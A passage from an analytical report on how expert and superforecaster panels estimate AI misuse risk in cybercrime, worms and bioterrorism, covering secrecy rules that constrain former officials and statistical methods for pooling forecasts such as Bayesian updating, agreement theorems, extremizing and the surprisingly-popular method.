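That last range is wide mainly because the organisers split the experts into two discussion groups, which reached different views. One group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. The other thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles and that few criminals know how to use an AI model well. On the fourth task, the published answers from the first group were 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two from the second were both 33%. If all the experts had discussed the questions together, they might have converged on either view, and the final figure would have looked much more certain.

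The discussions corrected some errors. On the easiest task, one participant lowered an estimate of 75% to 30%, close to everyone else's. Other problems came from the questions. Participants wanted to know how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and how skilled the average criminal group is at using AI. An investigator who had seen many case files might have known the last of these.

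Serving officials took part in this study. Of the nine participants who agreed to be named, one worked for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and two for Britain's AI Security Institute, all speaking for themselves. One of the nine also co-wrote the paper. The organisers made sure both groups had members from the public and private sectors. The published estimates are anonymous and do not show who worked for a government, so readers cannot tell whether the officials' answers differed from the rest.

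The answers are hard to check, even though there are many incidents. Companies find out about many of the attacks that succeed, but nobody counts the criminals who tried to write malware and gave up, so there is no solid record to compare with the 25%. Total damage is also uncertain. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, from GovAI, the research organisation where Righetti works, puts it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI raised the total by a fifth, the additional $100 billion would be enough for some AI companies to consider extra safeguards, but it would be far smaller than the uncertainty about the total.

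The benchmark offers a quicker test of at least the timing of the experts' hypothetical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast underestimated progress on Cybench during 2025 by 20 percentage points, though forecasts for several other benchmarks were about right. So the higher of the two estimates became relevant sooner than many forecasters expected.

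### Computer worms

Halstead and Righetti's study deals with a rarer and more damaging kind of attack, worms that destroy or lock up data. A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself. They concluded that the main obstacle for an attacker is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that works without the user doing anything. For their AI scenario, they supposed that a study at the end of 2025 would find that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop such an exploit within three months with AI's help. They also supposed that the AI was freely available and had no safeguards.

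Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in July and August 2025 and were paid an average of about $700 each. Only four of the experts replied to the second round, in December and January. That round was held partly so that participants could respond to a report by Anthropic on how attackers had misused its models. The panel could consider this previously private evidence because Anthropic chose to publish it.

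Assuming the AI scenario came true roughly tripled participants' median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. It also raised the expected damage from all such attacks two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Participants disagreed most about how willing states are to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. The median expert expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model became much better at this kind of work in 2026.

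None of these risk estimates can be properly scored against what happens in 2026, because both questions assumed conditions that didn't hold. The baseline question assumed that AI would stop improving, and the other assumed a particular study with a particular result.

Even the damage from past attacks is disputed. A dataset that Halstead and Righetti use lists the cost of a 2003 worm as $65 billion, which they consider far too high. They estimate that NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was plausibly the most damaging ever, cost roughly $10 billion. Their survey's threshold is also $10 billion, so forecasters answering the same question about 2017 could have disagreed for years about whether the threshold had been met.

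But the history of worms does help estimate how many people try when an attack is easy, which the biological studies couldn't measure. The same dataset lists 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023. In the early years, individual hackers launched them regularly, sometimes for money and sometimes apparently to cause disruption or show off. After software companies improved their security, such attacks became rare. A panel can use this public record to estimate willingness, but only four of the 17 worms damaged data, so the people who released the others may not have wanted to do anything so destructive.

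The two most recent attacks in the dataset, WannaCry and NotPetya, also show what a panel like this can miss. Both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret, and both came within three months after a group leaked them in April 2017. Before the leak, a panel with no access to the agency's secrets would have had to guess whether anyone had tools that powerful, while people who had worked on them already knew.

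## What can a former official bring to an open panel?

Former officials may have knowledge that would improve an AI misuse estimate, but they cannot legally share much of it, and some of it goes out of date after they leave. Before the National Security Agency's exploits leaked in 2017, for example, people who had worked on them could not legally have told a panel about them.

### Secrecy agreements

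Americans given classified access sign a standard agreement never to reveal classified information to anyone who lacks authorisation. Those who see "sensitive compartmented information", which comes from especially delicate sources or methods, sign a second form that requires prepublication review: they must send the agency any writing that might contain or derive from such information before they share it. Both agreements still apply after people leave the job, according to *Edgar v. Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021), a federal appeals court's opinion on whether the review system is constitutional.

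Agencies add rules of their own. The opinion describes four sets of them, including those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies:

| Agency | What former staff must submit | Time allowed for review |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Anything for the public that mentions the CIA, or intelligence on a subject where they had classified access | Usually 30 days |
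| Defense Department | Official information about military matters, national security or other major concerns of the department | 10 working days for papers, 30 for books |
| National Security Agency | Anything they are not sure is unclassified and approved for release | 25 days |
| ODNI | Any publication that discusses the office, the intelligence agencies or national security | 30 days |

A former official can break these rules without revealing a secret. Frank Snepp, a former CIA employee, published a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam without first submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court still found that he had breached his agreement and awarded his profits to the government. Three justices dissented, partly because he had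 not compromised any secret. By the majority's reasoning, the government could in principle claim the fee of a panelist who skipped a required review.

In *Edgar v. Haines*, five former employees argued that the rules for prepublication review were so broad and vague that they silenced lawful speech. One said that the CIA had taken eleven months to review his book. Another eventually published about 80% of what the reviewers had first cut. The court upheld the rules. Judge Niemeyer compares the system to a funnel, because agencies may review much more than they may remove.

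The court also explained that agencies may cut material that is already public because a former official who repeats a rumour may confirm what a journalist could only guess. The same could happen on a panel if a former counterterrorism analyst endorsed a newspaper's count of foiled plots. In an undated statement, ODNI tells former staff not to cite anonymous sources in the press if their apparent inside knowledge would tend to confirm a secret.

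Britain relies more on criminal law. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, current and former members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose, without authority, any information about security or intelligence gained through their work. Prosecutors don't have to show that the disclosure did harm, although they do for most other officials. The offence also covers statements that only purport to disclose such information. A retired British intelligence officer who told a panel "my estimate is high because of what I saw" might be taking a legal risk, even without describing what they saw.

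### When the answer is only a number

The agencies' public guidance doesn't mention surveys or forecasts, so whether a bare probability needs review depends on how one reads the general rules.

The CIA's prepublication review rules are the broadest. The CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* defines publication as communicating information in any form, including speech, to anyone other than the board or a person the agency has authorised to receive it. Giving an estimate to a survey organiser would count, even if the organiser never published the former official's name. The topics that need approval include scientific or technological developments discussed in an intelligence context. On a plain reading, a former CIA specialist in biological terrorism should ask the board before giving an estimate of an attempt rate.

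A Department of Justice (2010) rule is less strict. It requires review only if the person's own agreement does, and it exempts material based entirely on information from outside the job. It also lets people join interviews and panel discussions that they have no chance to prepare for. That permission would hardly cover Righetti's reviewers, who had time to prepare written estimates. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* lists remarks for panel discussions among the things the agency reviews. ODNI's instruction requires approval before a person takes part in panels, round tables or question-and-answer sessions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Requires Pre-Publication Review of All Public Information*.

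The CIA checks former employees' work only for classified information, so it won't necessarily block an answer they have to submit. An overall epidemic risk of 0.3% depends on so many judgments that a reviewer would probably find nothing to remove, but an estimate of how many plots the authorities stopped last year could be very close to a secret count. The CIA tells people writing résumés to replace budget and staff numbers with words such as "hundreds" or "several", and warns that harmless details can reveal a secret when combined. A reviewer who applied the same caution to a forecast would remove the number the panel needed.

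Narrower review rules might not help much. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), a congressional intelligence committee wanted to limit review to material that might reasonably contain or derive from classified information. But an official's sense of how common plots are could derive from classified files even if the official no longer remembers any particular file.

Approval can also be slow. The CIA warns that even a routine request may take several weeks to months. An official could get a first answer approved before a Delphi survey begins, but could not easily get a reply to another member's argument approved in time for the second round.

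### A partial view that ages

Even without these legal limits, few former officials could describe the whole threat. Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments, each with its own access list, so two people with the same clearance may have seen different evidence. Senior officials usually have access to more compartments but often read summaries. The analysts who read the original reports tend to know one region or group well.

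A former official's partial view can still be informative if the official knows what share of the cases they saw. Righetti's model implies about 13 serious attempts worldwide over five years. Suppose an official served for five years, saw the files on one attempt in four, and remembers four cases. The true rate could easily be twice the model's, but it could hardly be thirty times the model's, because the official would then have seen nearly a hundred cases. But the official may not know the share, because compartments hide how many other cases there are. If the share was one in forty, the same four cases would suggest about 160 attempts, roughly twelve times the model's number.

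A former official's knowledge also goes out of date. Andy Weber was the US assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs from 2009 to 2014, according to the Carnegie Council's *Andrew C. Weber*. ChatGPT came out eight years after he left, so what he learned in office about would-be attackers predates capable AI. A more recent official would have more relevant knowledge, but only if the job involved terrorism or weapons in the few years since capable AI appeared.

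Serving officials have fresher information, but many can't speak publicly. An undated CIA document tells current employees not to comment on intelligence or national security policy. This is one reason open panels turn to former officials. The restriction isn't universal, since American and British government staff joined the malware study.

### What may last

Some knowledge probably lasts longer. Someone who has followed hundreds of alarming reports to the end should have a sense of how often they come to nothing, even after forgetting the details. They may also know at what stage plots usually come to light. *Global Nature of Terrorism Drives Biosurveillance* reports that Weber, during his time in office, said biological attacks were difficult to learn about while people were still planning them. This suggests that when the count of known plots is low, agencies could have missed some.

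Former officials may also understand how attackers choose weapons. *Revolution or Evolution* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports a common complaint among the experts interviewed that risk analysts expect too much novelty from attackers. Most armed groups, and many states, stick to methods they already know. Conventional weapons are usually easier to get and control, so making a biological weapon easier to build may not make it anyone's first choice. This is a reason to doubt Righetti's assumption that the attempt rate outside the PhD group would double once people expected to succeed.

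In a public question-and-answer exchange, Weber said that terrorist groups had intended to use biological weapons throughout the past thirty years, but that the authorities had stopped them or they had lacked the skill. If he is right, AI that supplies the skill removes one of the main obstacles. Bajema and Zarka, by contrast, write that few such groups have moved from interest to action.

The two accounts may partly concern different things, because a handful of groups can be determined while most have no interest. But the difference matters for an AI misuse estimate, and an outsider cannot resolve it by asking who has better sources, because both Weber and some of Bajema and Zarka's experts may have had classified evidence for their views.

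### A panel of government advisers

Bajema and Zarka's study is one of the closest published examples of a panel built around government experience. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction, funded it. Bajema spent more than a decade working on nuclear policy and new technologies for the US government. She and Zarka gave priority to experts who actively advise or support government decision-makers, because they considered much of the literature speculative and the past cases too few to analyse statistically.

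The work took a year. The researchers read the literature, interviewed specialists, and used what they learned to write a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They directed respondents to the sections that matched their expertise and let them skip questions. At a workshop, experts from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and imagined how the next few years might go.

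| Subject | Respondents per question |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 20–42 |
| Biological weapons | 29–53 |
| Chemical weapons | 17–34 |

These figures can't be added to get the panel's size, because one person could answer more than one section. The biological panel was about as large as the group of 46 experts that Williams and colleagues surveyed. Bajema and Zarka list respondents' fields and types of organisation, but don't report how many were former officials or had clearances. An active adviser may have a current clearance, which would make them a different kind of source from someone who left government ten years ago.

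The experts broadly agreed that AI speeds up many parts of weapons development, and that it helps skilled and well-funded actors more than novices. They thought disinformation and help with planning were the most immediate dangers, and stressed that hands-on skill remains a barrier. The later laboratory trial gives some support to this last point, since few of its novices completed the tasks even with AI help. Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI's effect so far is evolutionary rather than revolutionary, but warn that this could change quickly.

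The published results contain no probabilities. Respondents mostly rated how far they agreed with statements, and the paper summarises their answers with phrases such as "most respondents" and "strong consensus". These ratings can't stand in for probabilities, because someone can strongly agree that AI could help with a task while thinking it very unlikely that anyone will attempt it. Senator Richard Lugar's office, by comparison, asked weapons specialists for percentages in the survey it published in 2005.

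"Evolution" could therefore describe a wide range of risks. In Righetti's AI scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, to roughly 1%. One reader might call that evolution, because most attackers would still fail and most years would pass without an epidemic, while another might call it a revolution. An AI company could not tell from Bajema and Zarka's conclusion whether their experts would accept Righetti's numbers, and could not use the conclusion to decide how much a safeguard is worth.

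### Weber's credence

In the same exchange, someone did ask Weber directly for a probability. They asked him to suppose that within 15 years people cause a biological catastrophe that kills more than 1% of the world's population, and to say how likely it is that AI was somehow involved.

After describing how AI could help both terrorists and more sophisticated actors, he replied that he "would not be at all surprised" if an AI-enabled catastrophe happened in that time. That is a serious warning from someone with long experience, but it doesn't tell us how probable he thinks a catastrophe is. People might say they wouldn't be surprised by something they thought had a 10% or a 60% chance of happening.

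Weber also seems to have answered a slightly different question. He was asked for a conditional forecast, the chance that AI would be "somehow involved" if a catastrophe happened. If almost everyone uses AI by then, that chance could be 90% even if the catastrophe itself has a one-in-a-thousand chance. To decide how far to restrict a model, a company would need to know how likely the catastrophe is and how much the model adds to the risk. Nothing suggests that secrecy rules kept Weber from giving a number. He may not have had one in mind, in which case a structured elicitation could have helped him work one out.

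### Asking about attackers in general

Security insiders can contribute more easily when the question is what a type of attacker could do. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report on preventing the theft of AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated how feasible each would be for different categories of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded states, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company.

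The report's acknowledgments include Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, and Anne Neuberger, then a serving White House official, among the experts who contributed ideas. They also include security chiefs from AI companies. Some of the experts chose not to be named, and according to the report, not everyone consulted agrees with all of its conclusions.

A person with a long career in intelligence can judge, without mentioning any particular operation, whether a well-funded state could manage a certain kind of break-in. RAND has since extended the framework to protecting the know-how behind AI models. But an estimate of what a state could do is little help in predicting how many states will try in a given year. Readers of the 2024 report also can't tell which estimates came from insiders, or whether the insiders disagreed with the company staff.

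### Interests and how to handle them

Many former officials go on to advise companies, seek government contracts or campaign for particular policies. An adviser to an AI company might prefer a low estimate that makes its products look safe, or a high one that justifies rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Someone who has spent years campaigning for biodefence funding may find it hard to conclude that the threat is small. Such interests can bias even an honest person's estimate, and secrecy makes the bias harder to detect.

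Guessing the direction of a bias is unreliable, though. The sponsor of Bajema and Zarka's study works to counter weapons of mass destruction and might be expected to welcome an alarming result, yet the study's conclusion was fairly calm. Weber is now an independent consultant and a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Andy Weber*. Readers should know about both roles, but neither is evidence that he slanted his answer.

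Organisers can limit the problem by naming the members and their interests while keeping individual answers anonymous. Readers can then see who took part, and members have less reason to answer in a way that pleases an employer or client. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Expert Insights for the US Department of Defense Biodefense Posture* (2022) took a similar approach to an online meeting in April 2022. It lists the participants, but the meeting was "not-for-attribution", so nobody's remarks would appear under their name.

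An organiser who knows who gave which answer can also publish the median with and without the members who declared an interest. Readers ought to know if the two differ a lot. But on a panel of six with only one former official, publishing both medians could reveal roughly what the official answered. That might defeat the anonymity that persuaded the official to take part. Even if the published results were anonymous, the official would still have a duty to get the answer reviewed.

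## Can a probability carry secret evidence without revealing it?

A former official may be able to give a panel a probability but not the secret evidence behind it. Under certain conditions, probability theory can show exactly how far the other members should move towards that probability without seeing the evidence. Panels on AI misuse rarely meet those conditions.

### Weighing evidence without seeing it

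Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.3% is the same as odds of about 1 to 332. In this form, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an agency receives a certain kind of alarming report in half of the years with an epidemic and in a tenth of the years without one. The ratio is 5, so an analyst who put the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% should raise it to about 1.5% after reading such a report. Counting years gives the same answer. Out of 100,000 years, 300 would have an epidemic, and the report would appear in 150 of them. It would also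 appear in 9,970 of the other 99,700 years, so an epidemic would follow in only 150 of the 10,120 years with a report, or about 1.5%.

A listener who trusts the analyst needs only the ratio. A ratio of 5 could come from an intercepted message, a foiled plot or a defector's testimony, and the listener can't tell which. In principle, then, a probability can convey how strong secret evidence is without revealing what it is. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib, write that knowing someone's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

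The summary covers only one question, though. Suppose the secret evidence was about biologists with PhDs and raised Righetti's baseline risk fivefold. That group accounts for most of his baseline but only about a fifth of the risk in his AI scenario, so the same evidence would roughly double the AI figure. Someone who knew the fivefold ratio but not what the evidence was about might multiply both figures by five.

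### The agreement theorems

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people will assign the same probability to an event, even if their evidence is quite different, if two conditions hold. First, they have the same prior, meaning the probability each would give before seeing any private evidence. Second, their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann says the probabilities become common knowledge if the two people tell them to each other and trust each other.

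He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased to any degree, with every degree equally likely at first. Two people each toss it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and says 1/3. When they share these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, so both move to 1/2, pooling their evidence without describing it.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how two people can reach agreement by taking turns stating their probabilities. Each statement rules out some of the things the speaker might have seen. If there are finitely many possibilities, the two eventually agree. This can take any number of turns, and both may repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last turn. A repeated probability can still be informative, because the speaker would have changed it if they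 had seen certain other evidence.

A Delphi survey usually stops after two or three rounds. If officials and biologists hold their positions throughout, that is little evidence that they have nothing more to learn from each other. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proved that almost any finite series of alternating probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. The only exception is a series in which one person claims complete certainty and the next statement differs. In one of the paper's examples, the two speakers say 25% four times between them and then both say 75%.

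Both agreement results assume that the speakers share a prior and report honestly. They also assume that each speaker knows what the other might have seen and which probability each possible finding would lead to. Economists call this a known information structure. Aumann mentions the Delphi technique as a practical way to reconcile probabilities and suggests that his theorem could provide its theoretical basis. But he adds that the exercise makes sense only if people disagree because they have different information, not different priors.

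Members of a misuse panel disagree for both reasons. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed widely about whether a trained biologist could make an unfamiliar virus, which doesn't depend mainly on secret information. An official who moves an answer towards the public estimate to avoid revealing anything also breaks the honesty assumption, without meaning to mislead anyone.

### What the insider started from

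If an outsider puts the probability at 0.3% and an insider puts it at 1.5%, how far the outsider should revise their estimate depends on what the insider believed before seeing the secret evidence. These figures are the two medians from the 2025 survey, treated here as the views of two people.

| Insider's probability before the secret evidence | Likelihood ratio of that evidence | Where the outsider should move |
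|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.5 | 0.45% |
| 1.5% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 3% | 0.5 | 0.15% |

In the first row, the two people started with the same probability, so the whole difference comes from the evidence and the outsider should adopt the insider's number. In the second, the insider started with a higher probability than the outsider, and the evidence raised it only a little. In the third, the secret file contained nothing useful.

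In the last row, the most awkward case, the insider was very worried before seeing reassuring evidence. The outsider should halve their 0.3% estimate, but will probably raise it if they hear only "1.5%" from someone with access. All four insiders give the same answer on a questionnaire.

A shared prior doesn't remove every ambiguity either. In a second version of Aumann's coin example, one person tosses four times and gets three heads, and the other gets one head in four. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, the same as after a single toss each. Neither knows how many times the other tossed, so each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses. They will still agree eventually if they keep exchanging probabilities, but only because Aumann assumes that they also share a prior about how many tosses each was allowed. Similarly, members of a panel would need to agree on how much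 intelligence a person in the official's old job was likely to see, which compartments make hard even for other officials to judge.

### Agreeing too early

Two people can also agree while their most important evidence stays private. A LessWrong review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. Two people each roll a fair die in secret and estimate the chance that they rolled the same number. Each says one in six, whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing by repeating their estimates. If they told each other what they rolled, they would know whether the numbers matched.

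Something similar could happen with misuse. One official may know that a group has recruited a skilled biologist, and another may know that the group wants to cause an epidemic. Righetti's model multiplies ability by willingness, so either fact alone might barely change an estimate, while the two together would be alarming. If neither official can explain their answer, both might say 0.3% and the organisers would record a consensus.

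*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) identifies a condition that prevents this. The two people's evidence must be substitutes, meaning that each piece is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two reports about the same plot would normally be substitutes. When a strict version of the condition holds, people who nearly agree are also near the estimate they would reach by sharing everything. *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014) shows that people who agree have also exchanged everything relevant if their pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed.

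The way we measure agreement also matters when events are rare. Frongillo and colleagues point out that estimates of one in a hundred and one in ten billion are very close by squared difference, even though two people who gave them would plainly disagree about the danger. They therefore extended their result to measures that treat such a gap as large.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis considered cases like the fair dice rare. In their 1982 model, a single exchange of probabilities almost always leads to the answer that full disclosure would give. The LessWrong review shows why by making the dice slightly unfair, so that a six comes up 17.0% of the time and the other numbers between 16.4% and 16.8%. Only someone who rolled a six would then put the chance of a match at 17.0%, so stating the probability reveals the roll.

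If listeners could work out a former official's secret from the probability, that would be a leak. The theory works best when every possible secret leads to a slightly different number and the listener knows which number goes with which secret. Rounding to the nearest whole per cent would hide the roll, since several rolls would produce the same answer, but the listener would learn less. On a real panel, outsiders usually couldn't decode even a precise number. They don't know what the official might have seen, which protects the secret but also keeps the panel from using the number properly.

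### Three officials, one report

If organisers recruit several former officials to get around the limits of relying on one, the right combined estimate depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Suppose three officials each started at 0.3% and now say 1.5%. If each had seen separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the combined ratio would be 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and the right estimate would be about 27%. If all three had read the same report, the evidence would count only once and the right estimate would still be 1.5%. If two had read the same report and the third had read an unrelated one, it would be about 7%.

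Counting the same evidence more than once, called double counting, would make the estimate here 18 times too high. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that no formula can detect it from the forecasts alone. They imagine a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random, and two people each see a flip of it land heads. Each should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined estimate should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip but rise to 4/5 if they saw different flips, even though both forecasts are 2/3 in either case.

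Ordinary specialists can avoid counting the same evidence twice by comparing sources. Former officials may be unable to, because naming a report they had both read could reveal a secret. In an anonymous Delphi survey, they also wouldn't know whom to ask.

Even a rough idea of the overlap helps. Suppose two officials each say 1.5%, and before hearing their answers the organiser thought there was an even chance that they had read the same report. With the report frequencies used earlier, the combined estimate should be about 2%, not halfway between 1.5% (if they read the same report) and 7% (if they read different ones). Alarming reports are uncommon, so when two people have each seen one, it is about 90% likely that they saw the same one. An organiser should suspect a common source more strongly when the evidence is more striking.

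### Losing the insiders in the middle

Published surveys make the opposite mistake more often, because they usually report a median. Suppose 5 members of a panel of 46 have seen evidence that justifies an estimate of 5%, and the other 41 all say 0.3%. The median is 0.3%, as it would be if the five had said 50% or had never joined. In a real panel, the other 41 would give varied answers, and the five high estimates would move the median up two or three places in the ranking, but it would still come from members who hadn't seen the evidence.

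If everyone had started from 0.3%, the evidence that moved the insiders to 5% would have a likelihood ratio of about 17. Anyone else who saw it would also move to 5%, so 5% is the best estimate for the whole panel. The mean of the 46 answers is 0.8%, which at least reflects the insiders' answers, but whether a mean or a median is the better summary also depends on how often extreme answers are mistakes.

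*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) proves that this problem goes well beyond medians. Even when forecasters are well calibrated, no average that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when they differ uses all of the forecasters' information, except in mathematical cases that Satopää considers unrealistic. The ordinary mean correctly handles evidence that everyone shares, but it gives too little weight to evidence that only one person has. A classified file that only one panelist has read is an extreme example.

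### Extremizing

One remedy is to average the forecasts and then move the result closer to 0% or 100%, which forecasters call extremizing. Satopää gives the example of two doctors who each say that a patient has a 90% chance of being healthy. One has seen only a scan and the other only a blood test. Every kind of average gives 90%, but a doctor who had seen both good results would be more confident.

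Forecasters usually extremize by moving the average towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. Satopää and colleagues explain why this should help when people hold different evidence, and they cite earlier work in which it improved forecasts of international events. But their detailed model assumes a prior of 50%. For a rare catastrophe, the nearer end is 0%, so the usual method can move the average in the wrong direction. If officials all started at 0.3% and their evidence raised the average to 1.5%, squaring the odds, a simple way to extremize, would lower it to 0.02%. That is less than a tenth of the risk they believed in before they saw any evidence.

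Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, avoid this by moving the average away from the prior. For a large panel, their method multiplies the distance between the two by about 1.7. An average of 1.5% becomes 2.4% if the prior was 0.3%, but 0.4% if the prior was 3%. So the organiser has to know the prior, which the published numbers don't include, and it has to be the same for everyone on the panel.

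The right amount of extremizing also depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) advises pushing the average only a little when the forecasters work closely together, and a lot when their sources are very different. Righetti's eleven reviewers had all read the same draft, which is a reason to extremize their average very little. Former officials from different agencies might have separate sources, or they might have read the same summaries.

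Neyman and Roughgarden work out how much an organiser can count on without knowing how far the experts' evidence overlaps. They score each method by its share of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the evidence could achieve. They assume the experts' evidence satisfies a version of the substitutes condition. With six experts, picking one at random guarantees 17% of the improvement, taking the average guarantees 28.5%, and extremizing the average by their chosen amount guarantees about 36%. These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better. But no fixed amount of extremizing can guarantee more than 49% for six experts, because the same amount can't suit both a group with identical evidence and a group with entirely separate evidence.

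On ordinary questions, organisers can choose the amount by checking what would have worked best in the past, but they can't do this for epidemics that have never happened.

### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method in which respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method picks the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

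Their best-known example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted. Insiders on a panel would be in a similar position, since they would know something and be aware that most of the others don't know it.

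Prelec and colleagues also prove that the extra question is necessary. Even an unlimited number of perfectly rational people who report only their probabilities can't supply enough information to identify the right answer. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), using imaginary respondents who reason perfectly:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
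|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any method that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. A method that also uses the predictions can tell the questions apart, because the predictions differ.

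In tests with real people on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Of these, the art prices are the closest to a rare event. Prelec and colleagues suggest that people pricing an unfamiliar work assume that expensive ones are rare, and so hesitate to call it expensive. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel got it right only 10% of the time. If so, each voter had already allowed for the supposed rarity of expensive art, and the vote counted that assumption again for every person. The method largely corrected this by requiring only about a quarter of the votes, instead of half, to call a work expensive.

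The evidence on future events is weaker. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tried the method on American football, basketball and elections. Among people who had done well on a knowledge test, it picked 60.2% of football winners, against 59.0% for a majority vote, and 82.7% of election winners, against 79.6%. Among people who merely rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, it did worse than a majority vote, at 71.8% against 77.3%. That last result is discouraging for an organiser who can't test what a former official knows.

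These were also contests between two sides, in which votes naturally split. If a panel votes on whether a human-caused epidemic will happen in 2028, everyone will say no, including an insider who puts the risk at 5%. The method needs some disagreement, and even when it works, it selects an answer without giving a probability. "No" would be the right choice whether the risk was 0.3% or 5%, but a company deciding on safeguards needs to know which figure is closer.

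The theory does allow organisers to count anyone whose probability is above a lower threshold, such as 1%, as voting yes. If only the five insiders on the panel of 46 were above it, "yes" would get 11% of the vote. Suppose the insiders expect 15% of the panel to vote yes. If the outsiders expect 5%, the average prediction is about 6% and "yes" is surprisingly popular. If the outsiders expect 20%, the average prediction is above 19% and "no" wins. The result would depend mostly on outsiders' guesses about how many worried people were on the panel. Under the theory, a surprisingly popular "yes" would also mean that the epidemic will happen, which no present-day intelligence file could establish.

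The method suits hidden facts much better than future disasters. An organiser could ask whether the authorities stopped more than ten serious plots in the past decade, and the answer from insiders who knew could prevail even if more people were guessing. But if this worked, the panel would publish a classified fact, so a review board would have good reason to stop the insiders from voting.

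## Do forecasters without clearances match analysts who have them?

Including secret evidence in a public estimate is worthwhile only if it makes the people who hold it more accurate. A well-known but overstated claim is that superforecasters using newspapers and search engines beat intelligence analysts with classified information by about 30%. If that were true of AI misuse, a panel would lose little by leaving out former officials. The figure comes from a real comparison, but that comparison didn't test superforecasters on their own, and most of the gap disappears when both sides use the same method.

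### Where the 30% came from

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a forecasting tournament for five teams from universities and industry. According to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), the intelligence community chose the questions, on topics such as oil prices, clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea, and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score.

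The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won easily. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined two years of forecasts by 743 of its volunteers. These volunteers knew more about politics than most people, and those who forecast well tended to keep doing so. The project named its top 2% superforecasters and put them in teams together.

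The intelligence agencies had their own prediction market on a classified network. Analysts used points instead of money to buy and sell shares that paid out if an event happened, so the share price served as the group's probability. Thousands joined and several hundred took part regularly, according to Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018).

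The 30% claim seems to have first appeared in a Washington Post column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Citing a participant in the project, he wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts. The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The following April, The Washington Times (2014), citing NPR, reported that the top 1% of volunteers beat "those with classified information". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) named "professional CIA analysts" as the group that did worse.

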